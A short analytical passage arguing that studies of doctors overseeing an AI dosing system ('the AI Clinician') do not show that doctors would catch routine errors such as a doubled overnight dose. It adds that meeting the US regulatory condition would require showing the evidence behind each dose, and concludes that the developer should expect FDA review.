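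The objections seem stronger, because the experiments show only that doctors can oversee a dosing system when the error is large, the patient is in front of them and someone asks for their verdict. A hospital would also depend on doctors to catch errors in other cases, such as a doubled dose at four in the morning, and nobody has tested those. A developer who cites "a doctor in the loop" as the main safeguard is therefore assuming, without evidence, that doctors would catch such errors.

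The American condition is even harder for a system like the AI Clinician to meet. A line of text with two doses doesn't give a doctor any basis for the recommendation to review, and a list of the patient's typical measurements gives the wrong basis. To come closer to meeting the condition, the screen would have to show the evidence behind the dose. Even then, a doctor with a collapsing patient may not have time to read it, so the developer should expect to go through FDA review.
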